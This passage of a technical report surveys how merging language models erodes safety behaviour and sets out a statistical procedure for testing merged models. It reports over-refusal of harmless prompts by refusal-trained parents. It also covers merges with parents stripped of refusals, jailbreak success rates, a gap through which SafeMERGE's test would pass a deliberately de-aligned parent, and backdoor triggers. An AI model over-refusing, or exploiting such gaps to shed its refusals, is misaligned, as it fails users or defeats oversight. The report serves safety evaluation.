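Mistral-7B-Instruct became less safe with the same mathematics merge. Its rate started at 48% and ranged from 51% to 65% across the merges that Ma and colleagues tried. A model with weak refusals may therefore lose more safety from a harmless merge than one with strong refusals.

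The idea that a single parent can make a merged model unsafe goes back to *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024). *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as finding that one misaligned parent can determine the merged model's safety behaviour while its scores on ordinary tasks barely change. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues generated synthetic safety examples and optimised the merge on them.

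Ma and colleagues found that the damage depends on the merge ratio. When they merged Qwen with a version modified not to refuse, the harmful-response rate rose to about 26% at a ratio of 0.2, 46% at 0.6 and 61% at 1. The four merging formulas gave nearly the same results. A reasoning parent that answers 46% of harmful requests is less extreme than a model modified not to refuse, but a reasoning merge usually needs a high share of that parent.

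These rates come from making each request once. When Ma and colleagues tried to get past the refusals, the Qwen mathematics merges gave harmful help in 66% to 76% of cases and the Llama ones in 22% to 24%. Merging didn't necessarily cause this weakness. Gemma-2-9B, for example, failed 64% of the time before merging and 60% after.

The same paper proposes a repair called SubSafe-Merge. It compares the original model with the version without refusals to find the directions in each layer that affect refusal, then removes any part of the new task vector that lies along them. The table shows harmful-response rates in percent for merges with the unrestricted model at a ratio of 0.6.

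| Model | Before merging | After merging | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 | 46 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48 | 59 | 48 |

Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, but the test is close to circular because about 99% of the unrestricted model's task vector, measured by squared length, lies along the directions that the repair removes. Removing them leaves about 8% of the vector's length, which the merge ratio reduces to 5%, so the repaired merge is nearly the same as the original model. A more useful test would merge a parent model that had gained a skill and lost its refusals in the same training.

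The repair failed on a parent that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning. Merging that parent into Qwen raised the harmful-response rate to 47%, and the repair lowered it only to 45%. Almost none of the parent's task vector lay in the directions that the method checks. This was also true of harmless fine-tunes in mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law, so a low overlap with those directions doesn't show that a parent is safe to merge.

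### Refusal without the ability to grade harm

Safety also includes judging how serious a request is, which may matter more than refusal in a hospital. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merged model keeps the ability to do both. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, on about 9,000 examples to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. They fine-tuned another copy on 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal shares. The table gives the results as percentages.

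| Model | Correct harm grade | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

Refusal survived every merge, and so did most of the refusal parent's over-refusal, while the ability to grade harm almost disappeared.

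Random guessing would earn 25% on the grading test, so the merges that scored below 1% had probably stopped giving a grade at all. The original model scored only 0.3%, which also suggests that the test depends heavily on answering in the right format. The linear average could no longer grade prompts, but it could still tell most harmful ones from harmless ones, refusing 81% of the harmful prompts and only 19% of the harmless ones. This does not fit well with Choudhary and colleagues' description of the loss as refusal overwriting recognition.

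They attribute the imbalance to the size of the weight changes. In each layer, the refusal model's change was four to five times as long as the grading model's, and the two were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011). Where the two changes had opposite signs, the refusal change was larger 73.5% of the time, so TIES would usually keep it.

To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. Large weight changes became far rarer, but grading didn't recover. The linear average graded 10.5% of prompts correctly, slightly fewer than before, and TIES graded 0.4%. Only DARE with TIES improved, to 20.0%, and its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. They interpret the experiment as support for the view that the size of the weight changes is the immediate cause. That seems generous, since three of the four formulas did no better with the smaller refusal change.

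A simpler explanation is dilution, since averaging the two models equally halves the grading model's changes to the original weights. Adding half of those changes to the original model, without the refusal model, would test this. Choudhary and colleagues don't report that control, and they leave a merge with changes of equal length to future work.

They also looked for damage in the model's 104 attention heads by finding the smallest set that each model needed for its task. The linear average still relied on 82% of the heads that only the refusal parent needed, but on 43% of those that only the grading parent needed. Keeping a head didn't guarantee keeping its function. Every merge retained about half or more of all the heads the grading parent needed, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

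The grading parent refused only 0.8% of harmful prompts, so this experiment shows that a parent that refuses almost nothing doesn't always spoil a merge. If the size of the changes does decide the outcome, a reasoning model that has moved far from its base could overwrite a lightly trained safety model. That would fit the harmful TIES merges at 14B and 32B, but it is a guess without the lengths of those models' task vectors.

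### SafeMERGE: correcting the layers that drift

Fine-tuning may make a domain model less safe before any merge. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on PubMedQA. All four gave more harmful answers afterwards, although the training data was harmless. Their method corrects the layers that seem responsible.

The fine-tuning uses LoRA adapters, so each layer has its own small weight change ΔW. SafeMERGE then works in four steps.

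1. Train a second adapter on up to 2,500 safety examples to make a safe model. The same safe model can serve for several domains.
2. In each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's. Call the difference V, and treat it as the change that made the model safe.
3. Compute ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW), which compares the fine-tuning change with a version of itself weighted towards the main directions in V.
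4. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW(safe). Otherwise leave the layer alone.

SafeMERGE therefore blends the flagged layers with the safe model's layers instead of discarding what the flagged layers learned. It changed 28 to 34 adapter layers, depending on the model. The table shows, as percentages, PubMedQA accuracy and the rate of harmful responses to DirectHarm, a set of direct harmful requests. Llama Guard judges whether the responses are harmful.

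| Model | Accuracy: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Harmful: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 55.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 14.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

The method kept the medical gains and made three of the four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Results were similar on a second set of harmful requests, HexPhi, and for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The merge needs no retraining and can run without a GPU, so most of the computation goes into training the safe adapter. The main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the most likely side effect of merging in a model trained to refuse.

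Someone who controls the fine-tuning can instead mix safety examples into the training data, which is simpler. This approach gave harmful-response rates of 11.8% to 13.1% across the four models, with almost the same accuracy. SafeMERGE is most useful when another team has already done the fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues say their test catches changes that are at right angles or opposed to the safety direction. It can't catch opposed changes, because reversing every sign in ΔW also reverses every sign in VVᵀΔW, which leaves the cosine between them the same. A fine-tune that undid the safety training would therefore pass as easily as one that repeated it. The measured improvements are still valid, but they come from models fine-tuned on harmless data, and the test could miss a parent model whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

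SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge use nearly opposite rules. SafeMERGE intervenes when a change overlaps little with the safety directions, whereas SubSafe-Merge removes the part of the change that lies along them. The methods estimate those directions from different pairs of models, so both could work on the problems they were designed for. Ma and colleagues report that the two performed equally well, but they describe SafeMERGE as deleting layers whose changes lie inside the safety directions, which isn't what the published method does.

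### AlignMerge: limiting movement in sensitive directions

Roy and colleagues build safety into the choice of merged weights. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for the change δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

Σ w(k)‖δ − Δ(k)‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b[max(0, A(min) − A(δ))]²

Δ(k) is the difference between parent k and the instruction-tuned model, and w(k) is that parent's share. The first term keeps the merge close to its parents. The second uses P to pick out the directions that strongly affect the model's answers to safety prompts, and penalises movement in them. The method finds these directions from gradients and measures distances using the same Fisher information as RCP-Merging. The third term applies only when a safety measure A falls below a chosen minimum. The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

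An example with one weight shows the effect of the second term. If a parent wants to move a weight by Δ, the first two terms are smallest at:

δ = gΔ / (g + af)

Here g is the weight's sensitivity on ordinary tasks and f its sensitivity on safety prompts. With g = 1, a = 1 and f = 4, a proposed change of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02. If f is zero, the weight moves by the full 0.10.

The safety measure A is high when the model's hidden states for safe and unsafe prompts form two tight, well-separated clusters. If the instruction-tuned model scores 0.90 and the user allows a 5% loss, the minimum is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.84 incurs a penalty of b × 0.015².

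Roy and colleagues merged a Llama-3 8B instruction model with a safety model and task specialists. The toxicity rate is a percentage, and the reasoning score is out of 100.

| Model | Toxicity rate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety parent | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| Task parents | 25.8 and 24.1 | 79.1 and 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 77.4 |
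| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the second term | 14.7 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the third term | 13.9 | 79.0 |

AlignMerge was nearly as safe as the safety parent and lost very little reasoning ability. Across four other model families, its toxicity rate averaged 8.9%, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging. But toxicity usually refers to abusive language, so dangerous instructions that are politely worded might not count.

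The second term has a similar weakness to SafeMERGE's test. It penalises movement in either direction, so it discourages changes that make the model safer as well as changes that make it less safe. Any safety improvement over the instruction-tuned model must therefore come from the safety parent's share of the average. Roy and colleagues give larger shares to parents that score better on the safety measure, which may partly explain the result.

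One column of their results also conflicts with the formula. It gives the first term as zero for the instruction-tuned model, but that model differs from the parents, so its distance from them can't be zero. The column may show distance from the starting model instead.

AlignMerge needs more preparation than SafeMERGE. The user must collect safety prompts, compute gradients and find the sensitive directions before solving for the merged weights. The third term depends on how the model responds as its weights change, so the method is close to training and may not meet this report's definition of training-free.

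### What happened with long-reasoning parents

SafeMERGE, AlignMerge and SubSafe-Merge have no published results on parent models identified as long-reasoning models. Of the protective methods covered here, only ReasonAny and LED-Merging (2025) have such results, and those for LED-Merging come from the comparison in *ReasonAny*.

LED-Merging takes the highest-gradient weights from both parents and removes overlaps. It selects only neurons that are important in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. In principle, the method prevents the reasoning parent's weights from overwriting neurons that are important to the safety parent.

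LED-Merging didn't protect the Qwen merges. Their harmful-response rate was between 33% and 36% at all three sizes, and higher than either parent's at 14B and 32B. The merges also lost much of their reasoning, solving only three, nine and six AIME problems in order of size. *ReasonAny* shares three researchers with LED-Merging, so poor use of a rival's method is less likely than usual to explain these results.

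The Llama result is hard to interpret. The LED-Merging model gave harmful help in only 2% of HarmBench cases, but its Safety-Tuned score was 2.93, far worse than either parent's. The two benchmarks may contain very different requests, or one of the scores may be wrong. Reading the outputs would be the quickest way to find out.

SafeMERGE would also be difficult to apply to a reasoning model because it assumes that the fine-tuned model started from an aligned one and drifted, but DeepSeek-AI built its distillations from pretrained models. A user could instead add the reasoning change to an instruction-tuned model and run the layer test on that change, but the blending step would then shrink the change in every flagged layer. With the safe model's share at 30%, a flagged layer would keep 70% of its reasoning change, close to the range in which Lan and colleagues found that Qwen3 merges gained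 or lost their ability to solve hard problems.

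## How to check that safety behaviour survived

A merged model needs its own safety test, because some merges in the previous results were less safe than either parent. The table lists the steps of a procedure in order, and its last column shows which steps have published support. The order is an inference, because no published study has run the whole sequence on a merge of a reasoning model and a domain model.

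| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the merge writes coherent text | Published results |
| 2 | Run both parents and the merge on the same prompts with the same settings | Published results on sampling; inference on templates |
| 3 | Grade the chain of thought and the final answer separately | Published results |
| 4 | Count refusals of harmless requests | Published results |
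| 5 | Test the hazards of the domain | Published benchmark for harmful requests; inference for bad advice |
| 6 | Test long and multi-turn conversations | Inference |
| 7 | Sample several answers to each prompt | Published results |
| 8 | Check the grader against human labels | Published results |
| 9 | Repeat the test after changing the merge ratio or quantising the model | Published method; inference for merges |

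### Coherence comes first

A harm classifier flags only harmful content, so a model that writes nonsense passes. According to *ReasonAny*, this is why the broken 7B TIES and DARE merges scored 0.02 and 0.00 on HarmBench, better than their safety parent.

The paper's other safety tests did not detect the problem either. Both broken merges scored 4.86 out of 5 on SafeChain, the same as the working ReasonAny merge. FuseLLM had the best Safety-Tuned score in the 7B comparison, better than the safety parent's, yet it answered fewer than 2% of GSM8K questions correctly. Its perplexity was slightly lower than the linear average's, so it would have passed any perplexity limit that the linear average passed. A coherence test should therefore include some easy questions with known answers.

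Asking the merged model about 200 ordinary questions, half of them from its specialist domain, would be a reasonable start. The tester should count empty, repetitive and irrelevant answers, answers that hit the token limit, and chains of thought that never close. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) points out that content-safety tools can't detect reasoning that stops early or gets stuck in a loop.

A model may also write coherently about ordinary topics but answer harmful prompts incoherently. Graders therefore need a third label, "incoherent", alongside "harmful" and "safe". If 8% of the answers to harmful prompts are harmful and 40% are incoherent, the harmful share of the coherent answers is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13%. That 13% is a better guide than the 8% to how often the model would give harmful answers if someone repaired the merge.

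Roy and colleagues point out that merging can make jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) more successful with little change in perplexity, so a merge that passes this step may still be unsafe.

### Give all three models the same test

*ReasonAny* ran its domain models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and its reasoning models at 0.6, which allows some randomness. The reasoning models also had a much higher token limit. Some of the difference between the parent models' safety scores may therefore come from these settings.

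Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models in *SafeChain* and found that generation settings affect safety results. For DeepSeek-AI's 7B Qwen distillation, the share of prompts on which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Unsafe answers also tended to be longer than safe ones, so a low token limit could cut off an answer before the harmful part. The safest choice is to give every model the reasoning parent's token limit and the temperature planned for actual use.

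The tester should also record how often each model writes a chain of thought. DeepSeek's models gave safer answers when Jiang and colleagues forced them to skip it. A merged model that sometimes skips its reasoning could look safe for that reason alone, and a different prompt might bring the reasoning back.

The tester should run both parents and the merged model with the chat template planned for the merged model. If a parent was trained with a different template, the tester can also run it with that template and report both results. This suggestion is an inference, but the second run would show whether a parent's low score comes from the unfamiliar template.

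The merge should mainly be compared with the domain parent, because the reasoning parent often sets a low standard. The 7B distillation gave safe answers to only 36% of the 310 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark. A merge that answered 60% safely would look like an improvement on that parent but be unacceptable in a hospital. If the domain parent has had no safety training either, the model already in service is a better reference. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) similarly compares instruction-tuned models with their distilled reasoning variants.

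The test prompts should include both direct and disguised harmful requests. QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely to 97% of the direct requests in StrongReject but only 64% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. None of the prompts should come from data used to train a parent model, calibrate the merge or choose its ratio.

### Harm in the chain of thought

Jiang and colleagues measured how often a safe answer follows harmful reasoning. They split the responses of DeepSeek's R1 models into a chain of thought and a final answer, and graded each part with the classifier Llama Guard. The table gives the share of responses with each combination of safe or unsafe reasoning and safe or unsafe answer.

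| Chain of thought | Final answer | StrongReject (%) | WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8 | 36.5 |

On StrongReject, 36.5% of responses were unsafe when only the final answer was checked, and 58.9% when harm in the chain of thought also counted. The answer was unsafe 61% of the time when the chain of thought was unsafe, compared with 4% when the chain of thought was safe. Unsafe reasoning can therefore be an early warning even when the final answer is acceptable.

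Which of the two figures should decide a release depends on who can read the reasoning. If the service shows the reasoning to users, harmful content in it counts as much as harmful content in the answer. The tester should record the reasoning even if the service hides it, because someone with the model's files can display it.

The SafeChain score in *ReasonAny* is an average rating, which is a poor substitute for these separate counts. It barely separates the 7B safety and reasoning parent models (4.90 and 4.61), although they differ greatly on HarmBench. Jiang and colleagues, who gave the name SafeChain to a collection of training examples, reported the share of safe responses instead.

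Safety is harder to judge in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, on 5,000 responses. The responses came from two ordinary reasoning models and two versions modified not to refuse. Fourteen of the guard models were best at judging prompts, second best at final answers and worst at chains of thought.

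The table shows some of the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags, and a perfect guard scores 100.

| Guard model | Prompt | Chain of thought | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

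The choice of guard matters more here than which part of the response it judges. A majority vote of three large language models set most of the labels, so a guard that shares their mistakes would score too high. Even the best guard was poor at quoting the passage that justified its verdict, so someone still has to read the responses to find the harmful sentences.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop of up to 20 F1 points when standard moderation tools judge chains of thought. The paper explains that these texts mix safe and unsafe material and often mention dangerous subjects for harmless reasons. Its labelling scheme treats a warning that an act is illegal as caution if a refusal follows, but as a superficial disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. A grader therefore has to read the whole chain of thought, not isolated sentences.

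### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless ones. Refusal rates for the two kinds of request can move in opposite directions. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained their refusal model on fewer examples, it refused fewer harmful prompts (77% instead of 88%) but slightly more harmless ones (31% instead of 26%).

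The most useful harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For example, a pharmacist might ask which common painkillers are most dangerous in overdose, or a nurse might ask how to recognise a patient who is hiding drug use. A medical model should answer both questions. General benchmarks contain few questions like these, so people who work in the field should write some. This advice is an inference. Whoever writes the prompts, the scores on harmful and harmless requests should appear side by side. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* reports both, as a safety score and a utility score.

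Graders should also distinguish refusals from cautious answers. A response that includes what the pharmacist should look for and a recommendation to call a poisons service is an answer, but a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't" may count it as a refusal.

### Unsafe advice in the domain

HarmBench contains requests for harmful help on many subjects but wasn't designed around medical practice. CARES, a benchmark from 2025, covers eight principles of medical safety with more than 18,000 prompts at four levels of harm. Some requests are direct, and others use indirect wording, obfuscation or role play. Choudhary and colleagues used CARES to train their grading model. In a release test, however, the merged model should answer the prompts normally and a grader should judge the answers. If either parent model was trained on CARES, the tester needs different prompts.

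Medical models can also hurt people who ask innocent questions. A merged model might recommend twice the correct dose or tell someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning. A harm classifier may well pass both answers because nothing in them looks malicious, and MedQA tests only whether the model picks the right multiple-choice option. The tester should add realistic cases in which a mistake would be serious, and ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A financial or legal model needs equivalent cases from its own field. None of the merging studies described so far includes this step, so recommending it is an inference.

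Huang and colleagues warn that merging can introduce new biases and jailbreak risks, and change what a model makes up. They say their merged models must not be used directly for high-risk decisions in medicine, law or finance.

### Conversations and other languages

Jiang and colleagues tested single prompts in English. But a patient may send a long medical history and ask several follow-up questions, and a model that refuses a dangerous request at the start of a conversation may answer it at the end. Merging could make this worse if the parent models handled long texts differently. Nobody seems to have measured this in merges of reasoning and domain models, so the recommendation to test long conversations is also based on inference.

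A simple version would put some of the same harmful requests after four harmless exchanges, and others after several thousand words of clinical notes. The tester should write the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every model. The models' replies will differ, so the whole conversation should count as one result.

Safety tests should be in the same language as the service. Guard models can also perform differently across languages. In *TRACE*, Llama Guard 4 scored 69.1 on English prompts and 57.4 on Chinese ones. Most of the other guards did better in Chinese, so testers can't assume that English is easier.

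### Several answers to each prompt

Because a model's answers vary, someone who gets a refusal may get an unsafe answer by asking again. Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt. Safe@1 is the share of all answers that were safe, and Safe@5 is the share of prompts for which all five were safe. For the 8B Llama distillation on 60 StrongReject prompts, Safe@1 was 47.7% and Safe@5 was 18.3%. A user who tried each prompt five times would therefore have received at least one unsafe answer for about 82% of the prompts.

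If the five answers had been independent, Safe@5 would have been only 0.477⁵, or about 2.5%. The real figure is much higher because the model refuses some prompts reliably and others hardly ever. Repeated answers to one prompt therefore carry less information than answers to different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, K answers to each of n prompts are worth about this many independent ones:

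nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If 200 prompts get five answers each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 333 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, when it estimates the margin of error. If the budget is limited, adding prompts narrows the margin more than adding answers per prompt, but only repeated answers show what happens when a user tries again.

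### Errors by the grader

Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic graders with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5% and a search for refusal phrases 70.2%. They had already removed 88 responses that the human labellers found unclear, so agreement on the full set would probably be lower.

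Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low rate. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, FPR the share of safe answers that the grader wrongly flags, and FNR the share of harmful answers that it misses. The share it flags, q, is then:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Rearranging gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Suppose 8% of a parent model's answers are harmful, and the grader misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The grader will flag 11% of all the answers. If the merged model is equally safe but its long answers raise the false-positive rate to 9%, the grader will flag 14.7% of its answers. The merged model would then seem almost four points less safe than its parent, only because of grading errors. Testers should therefore estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model.

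People should read every answer the automatic grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote them. Reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not missed harm. A second automatic grader is useful too. Djuhera and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3 against ShieldGemma-9B and found consistent trends. But these two guards scored only 66 and 58 on final answers in *TRACE*, so their agreement doesn't replace human reading.

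The tester should also check the results table for errors. In the *ReasonAny* table for the QwQ merge, the HarmBench column repeats the SafeChain scores. The table also lists a harmful-response rate of 4.83, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a merge gives 16 harmful answers to 200 independent prompts. The observed rate p̂ is 8%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, due to Wilson, is:

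[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%. A limit of 10% falls inside this interval, so the test can't show whether the merge meets that limit.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, when each model answers different prompts, the number needed per model is about:

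n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 8% and 12%, this gives about 880, which is more than HarmBench and StrongReject contain together.

A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 test prompts may still have a harmful-response rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 300 prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed. Some prompts tempt most models and others tempt almost none, so part of the variation in the two models' scores is shared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for this reason. The variance of the difference between models A and B is:

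Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

When the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance between their scores is positive, and subtracting it narrows the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that this reduction requires no extra data.

Suppose both models give harmful answers to 6% of the prompts, only the merge does on another 6%, and only the parent does on another 2%. The rates are again 12% and 8%, but the models differ on only 8% of the prompts. The number needed is now about:

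n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 385

That is less than half of 880. To get this benefit, the tester has to save the result for each prompt. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) calculates the standard error by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those differences by √n.

Related prompts need the same treatment as repeated answers, so five rewordings of one request form a single cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model for comparing several language models at once while accounting for clusters. It assumes that prompts are equally similar within every cluster, so its results are worth checking against the paired calculation when prompts are much more similar in some clusters than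 in others.

### Fixing the limits before the test

The tester should decide in advance how much worse the merged model may be, then require the whole margin of error around the measured difference to fall below that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that the merge is safe, because a test with twenty prompts would usually miss a difference even if there were one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance.

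The method has two other checks that a merging team could copy. The first is a null test, in which the team runs the same model through the test twice. Any difference beyond the expected noise reveals a fault in the procedure. The second is a positive control, a model with a known difference that the test should detect. For a merge, this could be a version of the domain parent modified not to refuse. If the test rates that version as safe, the team can't rely on its rating of the merge.

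The same checks suit quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *A Calibrated Instrument* adapts a procedure that measured how such changes affect output quality. A team that plans to release a quantised merge should test the quantised files and compare them with the unquantised version on the same prompts. Each new merge ratio needs the whole procedure again, because Ma and colleagues saw the harmful-response rate rise steadily as an unsafe parent's share of the merge increased.

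### An invented release decision

The hospital, models and results in this example are invented. A hospital has merged a medical model with a reasoning model to help its doctors draft answers to patients. Clinicians checked the automatic grades, and the table gives the corrected counts. Where the table limits an increase, the increase is measured from the original medical model, and the upper end of its 95% interval must stay within the limit.

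| Check | Medical parent | Reasoning parent | Merge | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent answers to 200 ordinary questions | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pass |
| Harmful answers to 600 harmful prompts | 48 | 240 | 57 | Increase of 3 points | Fail |
| Harmful chains of thought on those prompts | – | 310 | 130 | 30, if users can see them | Fail |
| Refusals of 400 harmless medical questions | 20 | 8 | 26 | Increase of 4 points | Pass |
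| Life-threatening advice in 300 clinical cases | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Harmful answers in 150 five-turn conversations | 12 | 66 | 24 | Increase of 5 points | Fail |

The result for harmful answers to single prompts is the hardest to interpret. Only the merged model failed on 20 of the 600 prompts, and only the medical parent failed on another 11. The merged model's failure rate is therefore higher by 9 ÷ 600, or 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to 3.3). This difference isn't statistically significant, but the merged model still fails the check because the interval extends past the 3-point limit. If the true increase is 1.5 points, the hospital would need about 1,800 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

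Testing more prompts wouldn't make the merged model pass the safety check, because the conversations show a clearer problem. Only the merged model failed in 17 conversations, and only the medical parent failed in 5. The merged model's failure rate is 8 percentage points higher, with an interval from 2 to 14. A test of single prompts would have missed most of this increase.

The hospital decides not to release the merge. Hiding the chain of thought from users would fix the failure in the third check but not the one in the last. The hospital instead builds a new merge that gives the reasoning model less weight, and repeats every check with new harmful prompts and conversations.

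### What no such test can show

A passing result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, and sampling a fixed prompt five times doesn't measure that risk. A parent model of unknown origin may also carry planted behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger and that ordinary tests miss. If the hospital publishes the merged weights, other people can fine-tune them, and the test results won't apply to the fine-tuned versions.

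A test of this size also can't rule out rare failures. The merge gave no life-threatening advice in 300 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 dangerous answers in 100,000 cases. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. Few hospitals could afford to have clinicians grade that many, which is a practical reason to require human oversight and logs of the model's behaviour after release, as Huang and colleagues do.
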